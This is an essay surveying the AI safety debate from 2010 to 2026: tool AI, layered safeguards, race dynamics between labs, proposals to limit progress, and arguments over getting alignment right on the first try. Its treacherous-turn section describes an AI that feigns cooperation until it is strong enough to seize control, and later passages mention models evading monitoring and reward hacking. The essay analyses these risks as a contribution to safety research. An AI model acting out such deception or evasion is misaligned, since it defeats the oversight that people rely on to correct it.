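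In *Reply to Holden on tool AI* (June 2012), Yudkowsky argued that a powerful tool would pose much of the same problem as an agent. A driver can judge a route by looking at it, but a superintelligence's plan might have far too many consequences for anyone to read. The tool would therefore have to select which ones to report, and selecting well would require knowing what people care about. He also denied that tools were the obvious form of AGI, since earlier thinkers on the subject had not proposed them.

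Muehlhauser, who had already read a draft of Karnofsky's criticism, thought the part about tools was mistaken but admitted that the institute had not clearly answered it in writing. Yudkowsky then showed in his reply that human review gets weaker as plans become more complicated, but not that it is useless for the simpler plans of early systems. Any lessons for making later systems safe would have to come from those simpler plans.

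Karnofsky's hopes also rested on his prediction that people would probably have to understand and formalize general intelligence before they could build AGI. He told Tallinn that a machine could learn general intelligence by trial and error only in a perfect simulation of the whole world. He pointed out that superhuman chess programs had come from people writing the right algorithm, not from a machine teaching itself from the rules. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero did teach itself chess from the rules, and today's language models acquired their abilities from data. Developers have therefore learned to build capable systems without much of the understanding that Karnofsky expected, a possibility that the commenter who answered Kruel had seen in 2010.

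### Imperfect safety measures

*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a post written with Kaj Sotala, concerns designs that people were already working on, such as OpenCog. These systems were big and messy, and combined many rough techniques that might interact in unexpected ways. The post predicts that teams that accept such techniques will finish long before a team that insists on a proof. It therefore recommends working on safeguards for messy systems, such as ways to confine an AGI before it becomes too powerful, alongside the theory.

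The post's best argument is that the institute would need these safeguards too. The institute's proof might contain an error, and even a correct proof would not cover the compromises made in the working system. If a takeoff was slow, early AGIs could also help with safety, either as test subjects or by working on the problem themselves, an approach the post credits to Goertzel and Pitt. The post concedes that pure theory would be the right choice if any messy AGI was certain to cause an immediate intelligence explosion, because no other approach would then have a chance of working.

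Yudkowsky's response in the comments was that he had often seen ideas that sounded to their inventors as if they had a 40 percent chance of working, and that he knew had none. His main example concerned an AI that rewrites itself. Suppose each rewrite has an independent chance ε of corrupting its goals. The chance that the goals survive n rewrites is

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting an AI's goals, the goals have a 99.9 percent chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites. Over a billion rewrites, the figure Yudkowsky used, the chance is practically zero. A 99 percent chance of surviving a billion rewrites requires an error rate of about one in 100 billion per rewrite. Testing could not establish a rate that low, because being reasonably confident of it would take some 300 billion trials without a failure.

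This is a strong case for wanting something like a proof before an AI rewrites itself a billion times. Imperfect measures are adequate for a system that its developers revise a thousand times, because it can tolerate a much higher error rate. The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects a corrupted goal. The goals may last much longer if people can find and reverse most errors as they occur, but the corrupted system would have to let them.

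Other commenters recommended several layers of security, so that one error would not be fatal. With three safeguards that each miss 30 percent of dangerous actions, all three miss

0.3³ = 2.7%

if their failures are independent, but 30 percent if they always fail together. One participant was virtually certain that a superhuman AI would find a single weakness that defeated every layer. Another called this attributing magical powers to the machine. The independent figure is too optimistic against an opponent that looks for weaknesses, but it is reasonable for an early system that makes mistakes without trying to escape.

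Yudkowsky accepted tripwires as a fallback because he thought they gave people a chance to discover that an approach was unsafe while they could still abandon it. He objected to developers who would detect a problem, correct it and announce that the AI was back on track. Passing a test is weaker evidence of safety for a repaired system, because the developers chose the repair with the test in mind. Learning by building therefore depends on how developers respond to a failure, and abandoning an approach costs a company much more than a repair does.

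A half-successful method might be worse than none. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a participant wanted to know how many designs close to a friendly AI would be worse than a paperclip maximizer. An AI that cares about people in a slightly wrong way might keep them alive in terrible conditions. The participant thought the only way to find out was to try building the systems, but learning the answer from a powerful AI would be a disaster.

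### The treacherous turn

In 2011 Tallinn quoted Nick Bostrom's remark that making a dumb AI smarter makes it safer, but "when smart, smarter is more dangerous". A driverless car that sees better has fewer accidents, for example, so people come to associate intelligence with safety. In his book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), Bostrom developed the remark into an argument he called the treacherous turn, which directly challenges the idea that building early systems teaches how to make later ones safe.

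Suppose an AI has a goal that conflicts with what people want, and understands that they will change it or switch it off if they notice. While they can still do so, the AI serves its goal best by cooperating. As it becomes more intelligent, it understands people better and cooperates more convincingly. Once it is too strong for anyone to stop, it no longer has a reason to cooperate. In Bostrom's version of this scenario, the AI then strikes without warning and forms a singleton, a single power that controls the world.

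An AI can also become dangerous without having hidden anything. It may pursue a goal by harmless means until it is clever enough to find a harmful means that works better, like the machine in Yudkowsky's example that learned to produce smiles. Nobody could discover a harmful plan beforehand because the AI would not yet have one.

In both cases the weak system behaves well because it is weak. If half of all systems are safe and safe systems always pass their tests, how strongly a pass indicates safety depends on how often unsafe systems also pass.

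| Chance that an unsafe system behaves well throughout the tests | Chance that a system that passes is safe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 100% | 50% |

If an unsafe system fails at random, more tests make it less likely to pass them all. But if it behaves well because it is weak, people know no more about whether it is safe after a thousand tests than they did before the first. A long record of improving behaviour does not help either, since Bostrom expected unsafe systems to produce the same record.

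In the last row, the chance that the system is safe is still 50 percent, as assumed at the start. If people had good reasons to believe that 95 percent of systems were safe, the treacherous turn would leave that figure at 95 percent. The possibility of a treacherous turn removes the reassurance that tests seem to offer, but someone who says disaster is likely still needs a separate reason to think that unsafe goals are common.

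Bostrom thought trial and error would have a "quite limited" role in solving the control problem, although he expected learning from experience to play a large part in building AI. Kruel's critic had said something similar. If both were right, building early systems would mainly show people how to make AI more powerful.

### Goertzel's reply

In 2015, Goertzel reviewed Bostrom's book and accepted that nobody could rule out a treacherous turn, but he saw no reason to expect one. He complained that Bostrom kept treating what was possible as likely. As in 2010, he objected that nobody would pick an AGI at random from all possible minds. He thought a machine that absorbed human values through long contact with people might avoid the errors of one that pursued a single stated goal, though he conceded that it could learn the wrong lessons or turn treacherous.

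Goertzel also suggested using simulations and AIs below the human level to study when agents tend to turn on their makers, and whether a closer relationship with the makers makes this less likely. The suggestion has merit because a treacherous turn depends on how strong the AI is compared with its overseers, so researchers can test a weak AI by giving it a weak overseer or a simulated chance to act unobserved. If it turns, they have learned something important at little risk. If it doesn't, the result is weaker evidence, since the AI may have recognized the test or may be unable to plan a betrayal. Researchers have since run experiments of this kind on working models.

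Goertzel's other concessions create more problems for his programme. He tended to agree with Bostrom and Yudkowsky that an AGI with human-friendly goals would probably lose them if people let it modify itself freely. He also expected the gap between human-level AGI and a world-transforming superintelligence to be significantly less than 16 years. If he was right, the good behaviour of a toddler-level AGI is poor evidence of how much later versions would behave, and people would have little time to study the versions in between.

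He disagreed with Bostrom and Yudkowsky mainly about whether an AGI whose goals had changed would kill people. He thought it might go elsewhere and leave humanity alone, but admitted that people could no more predict this than ants could predict what human settlers will do to their colonies. Experiments on a toddler-level AGI would not settle the question. For early systems to help make later ones safe, his programme would have to discover how an AGI's goals change as it modifies itself, and how to influence that change.

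### What learning by building requires

Lessons from weak systems help make strong ones safe only if they still hold for the strong ones. Bostrom showed that a record of good behaviour in weak systems may not predict how strong ones will behave. An explanation of why a system behaves well is more useful, because people can check whether the same causes are present in its successor. Goertzel's third step, the theory, therefore matters more than the observations that lead to it. He and the theory-first camp both wanted a theory before anyone built a superintelligence, but they disagreed about whether people could develop that theory without first building fairly capable systems.

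People must also notice a failure and survive it to learn from it. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention the "flash crash" of 2010, when rapid automated trading contributed to a sudden stock market fall. Automated systems can do such damage before a supervisor can react, but everyone could see the fall, and the market recovered. If an AI gives slightly bad advice for years, people may survive the resulting failure but never notice it. They would notice a hard takeoff, but Tallinn called it a one-way transition, which people could neither correct nor reverse. Early systems can teach people about such a failure only if it also occurs in a smaller, recoverable form.

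Finally, safety knowledge has to outpace the capability that the same work spreads. If a line of research raises the chance that somebody builds AGI by a fraction g, it reduces the total risk only if it also lowers the conditional risk by more than

g / (1 + g)

Research that makes AGI 25 percent more likely, for instance by raising its probability from 40 to 50 percent, has to cut the conditional risk by more than 20 percent to lower the overall risk. That cut is an average over all the projects that might succeed, and they will not use the results equally. Nearly every project wants methods that make its AI more capable, while safety methods take time and money. If the projects that adopt the safety methods account for only a third of the chance of success, and all projects began with the same conditional risk, the adopters have to cut theirs by more than 60 percent to bring the average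 down by more than 20 percent.

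## 2010–2026: What one careful project changes when others are racing

Around 2010, two people in an online discussion argued about whether the Singularity Institute should build a Friendly AI. The critic imagined N projects in the world, each of which might almost succeed and so endanger everyone. If the institute started its own, there would be N + 1. The institute also wanted its AI to be general-purpose, independent of people and able to improve itself indefinitely, the same properties that worried it in other people's designs. The critic thought the institute should instead build limited tools to help the existing projects avoid mistakes.

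The defender replied that the critic had ignored what would happen if the institute stayed out. Somebody else might then build an unfriendly AGI, which a Friendly AI would prevent if it arrived first. The institute's attempt would increase the danger only if its AI was more likely to turn out badly than an unsafe AGI was to arrive if the institute stayed out. The defender added that the project's share of the total danger shrinks as N grows, while its contribution to safety stays the same, or grows if its work helps whichever project wins.

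Let a be the chance that the careful project reaches AGI first, and u the chance that, in those cases, somebody else would otherwise have built one. If the conditional risk is q₁ for the careful project and q₂ for the others, the project changes the total risk by

a × (q₁ − u × q₂)

so it makes the world safer if q₁ is less than u × q₂. For the 50 independent projects in the earlier example, u is about 40 percent and q₂ is 80 percent, so a newcomer has to get its own conditional risk below about 32 percent to do any good. With 500 such projects somebody else is almost certain to succeed, and the threshold rises to about 79 percent. The defender was therefore right that a careful project is easier to justify in a crowded field.

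But the formula assumes that the other projects carry on as before. A newcomer that makes them hurry or take fewer precautions may do harm even if its own AGI would be perfectly safe.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition to build the first AI affects the precautions teams take. Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

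A team that abandons all its precautions gains one point. If μ is 10, one point seldom decides the race, so skill matters much more than recklessness. If μ is 0.1, almost any team can win by being reckless enough.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

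They begin with teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (e × n)

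and the teams choose full safety if this comes to 1 or more.

When two bitter rivals compete with e = 1 and μ = 1.5, each chooses a safety level of 75 percent, so the chance of disaster is 25 percent. Neither gains by going lower. Cutting safety by one percentage point would raise a team's chance of winning by about 0.67 points, which would add 0.5 points to its expected payoff, but the added danger in the races it would have won anyway would lower that payoff by the same amount.

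Now suppose each team learns its own capability but not its rival's. In equilibrium, a team with capability x chooses

s = x / (e × n − e + 1)

up to a maximum of 1, which for these two rivals is half its capability. The more capable team always wins. Its capability averages 1, so its safety averages 50 percent, and the chance of disaster doubles to 50 percent. Weaker teams now cut more corners, so the scores bunch together, and a small further cut gets a team past more of its possible opponents.

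If every team's capability is public, the gap between the top two teams determines how careful the winner can be. If one team has a capability of 1.2 and the other 0.9, the weaker team would take almost any risk to win, since it gets nothing from its rival's success. The stronger team can be sure of winning only if it lowers its safety to 30 percent, because its rival would then have to abandon safety entirely to match it. In general, the leader's safety is the gap divided by e, again up to 1. Averaged over all possible gaps, the chance of disaster is 52 percent.

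The formulas give the following chances of disaster for other cases.

| Teams, enmity and μ | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 5 | 0% | 1.3% | 22% |

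More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then take risks, and the winner among five teams is less likely to be weak than the winner among two. In every case, the danger is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Whether it is safer for teams to know only their own capability or everybody's depends on how hostile they are to each other and how much capability matters.

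Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams, merging them, and steering research towards methods that offer little reward for taking risks. Nobody has measured e or μ for real laboratories, so the model's percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that teams know exactly how much danger each shortcut adds, and that the race ends when the first AI is built. A company that believes its shortcuts are harmless would take more of them than the model predicts.

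### Adding a team that refuses to cut corners

All the teams in the model respond to the same incentives, so none of them is careful on principle. Suppose one team promises full safety whatever happens, and the others believe it. With e = 1, μ = 1.5 and no team's capability known, the same method gives these results.

| Teams in the race | Safety chosen by each ordinary team | Total chance of disaster |
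|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary teams | 75% | 25% |
| Two ordinary teams and one fully safe team | 64% | 31% |
| Three ordinary teams | 50% | 50% |
| One ordinary team and one fully safe team | 90% | 5% |

The third team cannot cause a disaster, and it wins about 15 percent of the time. Adding it still raises the total risk from 25 to 31 percent, because the other two teams cut their precautions in response to the extra competition. This is a stronger form of the N + 1 argument than the critic gave in 2010, since it applies even to a project with a conditional risk of zero.

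The last row favours the defender. If the fully safe team replaces one of the original two, the risk falls to about 5 percent. Its rival can then be more careful, and the safe team ends up better off than it was when both were cutting corners. The effect of a careful company therefore depends heavily on whether it replaces a competitor or becomes an additional one, and on whether its rivals believe its promises.

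### When the most optimistic group decides

Groups can do harm even if they all want the same thing and don't care who gets the credit. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) consider several well-meaning agents, any one of which can take a step that affects everybody. If each relies on its own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best for the world, because only one agent has to overestimate the benefits.

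For example, suppose launching a certain AI would do one unit of harm. Each group estimates its value with an error that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one unit, and launches if the estimate is positive. A single group makes this mistake 16 percent of the time. If there are five groups with independent errors, the chance that at least one launches is

1 − 0.841⁵ ≈ 58%

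and with ten groups it is 82 percent. None of them needs to be reckless.

In the 2016 journal version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that agents in this position should give weight to what the others think instead of acting alone. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that they admit history does not clearly support this principle. People who acted without general approval have also done a lot of good.

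Another reply, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues that the curse does not affect every agent, because a rational one can allow for it. In the example, each of the five groups could require an estimated benefit of at least 0.83 units before launching. The chance of a harmful launch would then fall back to 16 percent. If the launch would do one unit of good, at least one group would still go ahead 98 percent of the time. This correction is easy to make, but it works only if every group applies it, and a group that has convinced itself it is the exception probably won't.

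In the race model, teams understand the danger and take risks because they want to win, whereas the curse affects teams that want the best for everyone but disagree about the facts. AI companies probably suffer from both problems. People who think the danger is too great can leave, as Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, and the decisions then fall to those who remain. But optimism isn't the only reason people stay, since Evan Hubinger gave a frightening estimate of the risk and kept his job.

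### How three laboratories justified joining the race

Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, two years after arguing that the first powerful AGI should come from people who worried about safety. Other founders later used the same reasoning. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

OpenAI's founders started their own project in 2015. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), they thought a nonprofit would be the most trustworthy builder and guardian of AGI, unlike the profit-seeking laboratory at Google that then led the field. They were offering a safer alternative to that laboratory, which one of its own founders had hoped would be the safer project.

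OpenAI's articles of incorporation made building AGI secondary to ensuring that it benefits humanity. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed plans to weaken the nonprofit's control, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". The company's 2018 charter promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it.

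In the race model's terms, the charter promised an e of zero towards a suitable rival. A team with an e of zero does not mind who wins, so it has no reason to trade safety for speed. But OpenAI reserved the right to judge which rivals qualified and when they were close enough to building AGI, and a company in a tight race has a strong incentive to decide that no rival qualifies.

OpenAI also argued, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, that deploying weaker systems first would make the transition safer by giving people, institutions and regulators time to adapt. This applies Goertzel's idea of learning by building, with the public as part of the experiment. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, was critical of how this worked in practice. When he left in 2024, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted by Axios.

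Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. Amodei (2026) explains the reasoning in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and thinks that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He also thinks that a company that made those choices could influence everybody else, making the overall risk lower than if the company did not exist. The two participants had argued about this same comparison in 2010.

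Amodei calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt Anthropic's safety methods once it publishes them, and they may copy its practices to compete for staff and customers. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

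In the race model, safety only slows a team down. If it also attracts good engineers, a team loses less by being careful, and its rivals gain less by being reckless. Amodei's argument is strongest for practices that outsiders can see and that take little time or money. It is weaker for a long delay, which might appeal to recruits but could lose a company its lead.

### Whether each newcomer sped up the others

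Critics reply that three successive attempts to create a careful AGI developer have produced three companies racing one another. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit because he considers even the best current safety practices woefully inadequate. Amodei concedes part of the criticism, writing that a leading company has more influence over the others "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

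The post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that Amodei gave the investor Dustin Moskovitz the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The post describes this as the company's general attitude around 2022, though not a firm public commitment. By 2024 Anthropic was advertising models that outperformed its competitors'. It may have had good reasons to change course, but anyone who had supported it as a careful follower was now backing a company with a different strategy.

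Leading companies also help the ones behind them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow closely. Followers can train on the leaders' outputs, copy methods already proven efficient, read researchers' posts and steal secrets. The estimated difference of about seven months combines the influence of every American laboratory, so it cannot show how much any one of them contributed.

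There is also evidence that Anthropic was not the main cause of the rush. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, months before Anthropic offered a model to the public. This helps Anthropic's case more than the general case for careful builders, because OpenAI had also started as a careful builder. Google had ample money and computers, and might have set off a similar race a few years later if neither company had existed.

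Anthropic has sometimes lost ground by being cautious. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and that Amodei believed it had probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. In November he announced that Anthropic had also postponed training its next base model by at least six weeks. The post objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can check when the training starts, and that the company kept releasing new products in the meantime. Rivals who can't check a delay have little reason to slow down in response. In the race model, the fully safe team made its rival more careful only because the rival believed the team's promise.

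The best evidence for a race to the top concerns independent inspection. Although the practice is burdensome, Anthropic promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, soon said it would do the same, as reported in Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. According to Mowshowitz, however, neither company has given its evaluators all the access it promised, partly because both have commercial secrets to protect.

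This evidence shows that the companies copy one another's safety practices, mostly the less burdensome ones, and copy one another's technical advances within months. It can't establish whether the world is safer with Anthropic in it, because nobody can observe 2026 without the company.

### Attempts to agree on a limit

In 2023, before the race became so close, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* proposed that the leading projects could agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year. An international authority like the one for nuclear energy would eventually inspect the largest projects. Such an agreement would let every team be more careful without falling behind, which no team in the race model can achieve alone.

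By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories, including senior executives, had asked the US government to help create the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published similar proposals for regulation within five weeks (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). The three heads agreed about the danger, but stopping alone would have put any one of their companies at too great a disadvantage. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did.

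In September 2026, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would let in independent evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He warned that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, even if their motives are good.

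Amodei asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. A law that imposed the same limits on everyone would avoid this problem, and in November Amodei proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI could improve itself.

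Governments were less enthusiastic. President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto Romero in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

Companies that want a common limit also need to agree on what to measure. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a proposal in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It concerns how well a model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, after pretraining. Researchers can test a model on N tokens that it has not seen before. If it gives the correct tokens probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its loss is

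−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

and a lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is another way of expressing the same quantity. On OpenAI's test, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, the company's models developed remarkable abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity that nobody had known would appear at that level.

Pachocki wants laboratories to agree on a loss that none of them will go below until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, is a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. He expects more abilities to emerge at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, and admits that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

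On 30 November, Altman and Brockman made a wider case for limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Laboratories would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, starting with the ability to monitor their models.

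They also revealed that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". The company did not know whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. With a common limit, each company could be cautious without worrying that another was using the time to overtake it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he thought loss had three serious drawbacks as a limit.

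He first objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives his figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. They compare loss with Anthropic's index of general ability.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

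A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Kaplan found the same problem in Anthropic's own models. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Second, a company could adjust its training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report, adds that Kaplan thought evading the limit like this would cost almost nothing. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their figures are hard to compare even if everyone is honest.

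Kaplan's third objection is the most worrying. If companies agree to restrict only pretraining, they will probably do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that pursues the wrong aims. For example, faulty scoring can encourage reward hacks. A limit on loss might therefore slow the companies down but also make their models less safe.

These objections count against relying on loss alone, but OpenAI's Altman and Brockman wanted to use it alongside other evaluations. Kaplan recommends also measuring the abilities of fully trained models, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. He would like companies to wait before using a new model to build its successor. These measures cover more of the danger, but several of them require judgement, and companies in a race will be tempted to judge in their own favour. The embedded evaluators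 may therefore matter more to an agreement than the choice of measure.

Publishing the figures also carries a risk because, as Pachocki acknowledged, they show competitors where OpenAI stands. In the two-team example, letting teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own raises the chance of disaster slightly if they are bitter enemies, but lowers it if they are less hostile. However, the model does not include agreements between teams. Rivals need to know who has reached a limit in order to enforce it, and a limit that holds could reduce the danger by much more than the information adds.

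The companies involved are nearly all American, and an agreement among them would not bind anyone in China. But ChinaTalk thinks the United States could slow down without losing its lead. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. This removes one common objection to acting without China, but it does not show that the time gained would be enough.

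Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, and so probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and to show China that the offer to negotiate is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

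## 2022–2026: Whether safety must be right on the first attempt

The case for a long pause is strongest if people will get only one chance to make a superintelligence safe. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, posted in June 2022 and later republished by MIRI (the former Singularity Institute), Yudkowsky argued that they will get only one. He no longer asked for a proof of friendliness and would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thought existing methods were not on course to produce even that.

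Yudkowsky thought the problem could be solved. If people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, he thought they could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months, because the book would contain the simple ideas that work. Researchers used a complicated function, the sigmoid, in neural networks for decades before discovering that max(x, 0) worked much better. Yudkowsky expected people to build the first superintelligence with safety methods comparable to the sigmoid, and to have no chance to start again.

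### Systems that nobody designed

The argument Goertzel attacked in 2010 started from minds picked at random, which nobody planned to build, whereas the later version starts from how companies actually make AI. They train a model instead of programming it, so it ends up with whatever goals the training happens to produce. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares describe such systems as grown rather than crafted. They conclude that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own" (quoted in Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, 2025).

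Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, but people came to want food, sex and status instead, and once they had the technology they invented contraception. *AGI Ruin* stresses that human desires and genetic success went together fairly well for tens of thousands of years and diverged only late, in a short burst of progress.

He also thinks training corrects beliefs better than it corrects goals. A model with a false belief makes wrong predictions, which lower its score, so training removes the belief. If a model has the wrong goal but behaves well in every case its developers check, nothing lowers its score and the goal stays. He therefore expects a model's abilities to carry over to new situations more reliably than its good behaviour.

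This is a good reason to expect some mismatch between what developers want and what they get. To show that the mismatch is fatal, Yudkowsky also has to show that people could not correct it.

### The first critical try

*AGI Ruin* defines a critical try as operating an AI strong enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. People can learn from their mistakes with weaker systems, but the methods they develop on those systems have to work the first time on the strong one, because a mistake there would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

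Yudkowsky gives several reasons why safety work on weak AIs might not carry over to more capable ones. A weak AI never has a real opportunity to overthrow its makers, so nobody can observe what it would do with one. Researchers can stage such an opportunity in a toy setting and train the bad behaviour away, but he expects the repair to be shallow and to break in a much more intelligent system. Some faults may not exist until a system is highly capable. His rough guess is that if deception, the subject of Bostrom's treacherous turn, appears about as early as the average problem, around half of all the problems will appear only after AIs have begun hiding their faults.

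An invented example shows how much depends on the chance to correct mistakes. Suppose 20 separate things must go right, and people have a 90 percent chance of getting each one right the first time. If any error is fatal, they succeed with a probability of

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

If they can find and repair nine out of ten of their errors before it is too late, each item has a 99 percent chance of ending up right, and the probability becomes

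0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

The people are equally skilled in both cases. Anyone who thinks most errors will be visible and fixable can accept Yudkowsky's whole list of difficulties and still expect to survive.

### From a rescue by AGI to an international ban

The claim that a successful project would end in disaster became narrower after 2010. The Scary Idea applied to anyone who built AGI without a provably safe design, while the book's claim applies only to groups that build a superintelligence with methods remotely like today's. This leaves open whether very different methods could be safe, but in practice the claim still applies to every leading company.

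The Singularity Institute had planned to build a Friendly AI before anyone else built an unfriendly one, and *AGI Ruin* kept part of that plan. Yudkowsky wrote that people could not just decide not to build AGI, because GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, were everywhere, and within two years of one group becoming able to destroy the world, five more would be able to as well. He concluded that a safe AGI would have to do something drastic to stop the other groups. His example was destroying all the world's GPUs, though he said he did not advocate this and used it only to indicate how powerful the AGI would need to be.

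The same passage mentions one alternative, a complete worldwide halt to progress in hardware and software. By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares had come to favour a policy of that kind. According to a summary by S.K., a LessWrong user who defends the book, its chapters from the twelfth onwards argue for international coordination to stop anyone building superintelligence before alignment is solved. *The Problem*, an essay that makes a similar case, says the main way to avoid catastrophe is "to not build ASI [artificial superintelligence] at all".

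Unlike the earlier plan, a ban does not require anyone to solve alignment first, but it does require governments to cooperate on a scale that Yudkowsky had not thought worth planning for in 2022. If they manage it, the number of careful projects no longer matters much, because nobody is allowed to finish building AGI.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano responded to *AGI Ruin* later in June 2022. He had worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers people rate highly. RLHF made modern chatbots possible. It is also a clear example of learning by building, since developers find out what people dislike about a working model and train it again.

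*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) accepts much of Yudkowsky's argument. Christiano thought there was a good chance that AI systems would deliberately and permanently disempower humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup and without a clear warning. He agreed that people had to get alignment right on the first critical try, but thought they could still learn about it beforehand from experiments and failures.

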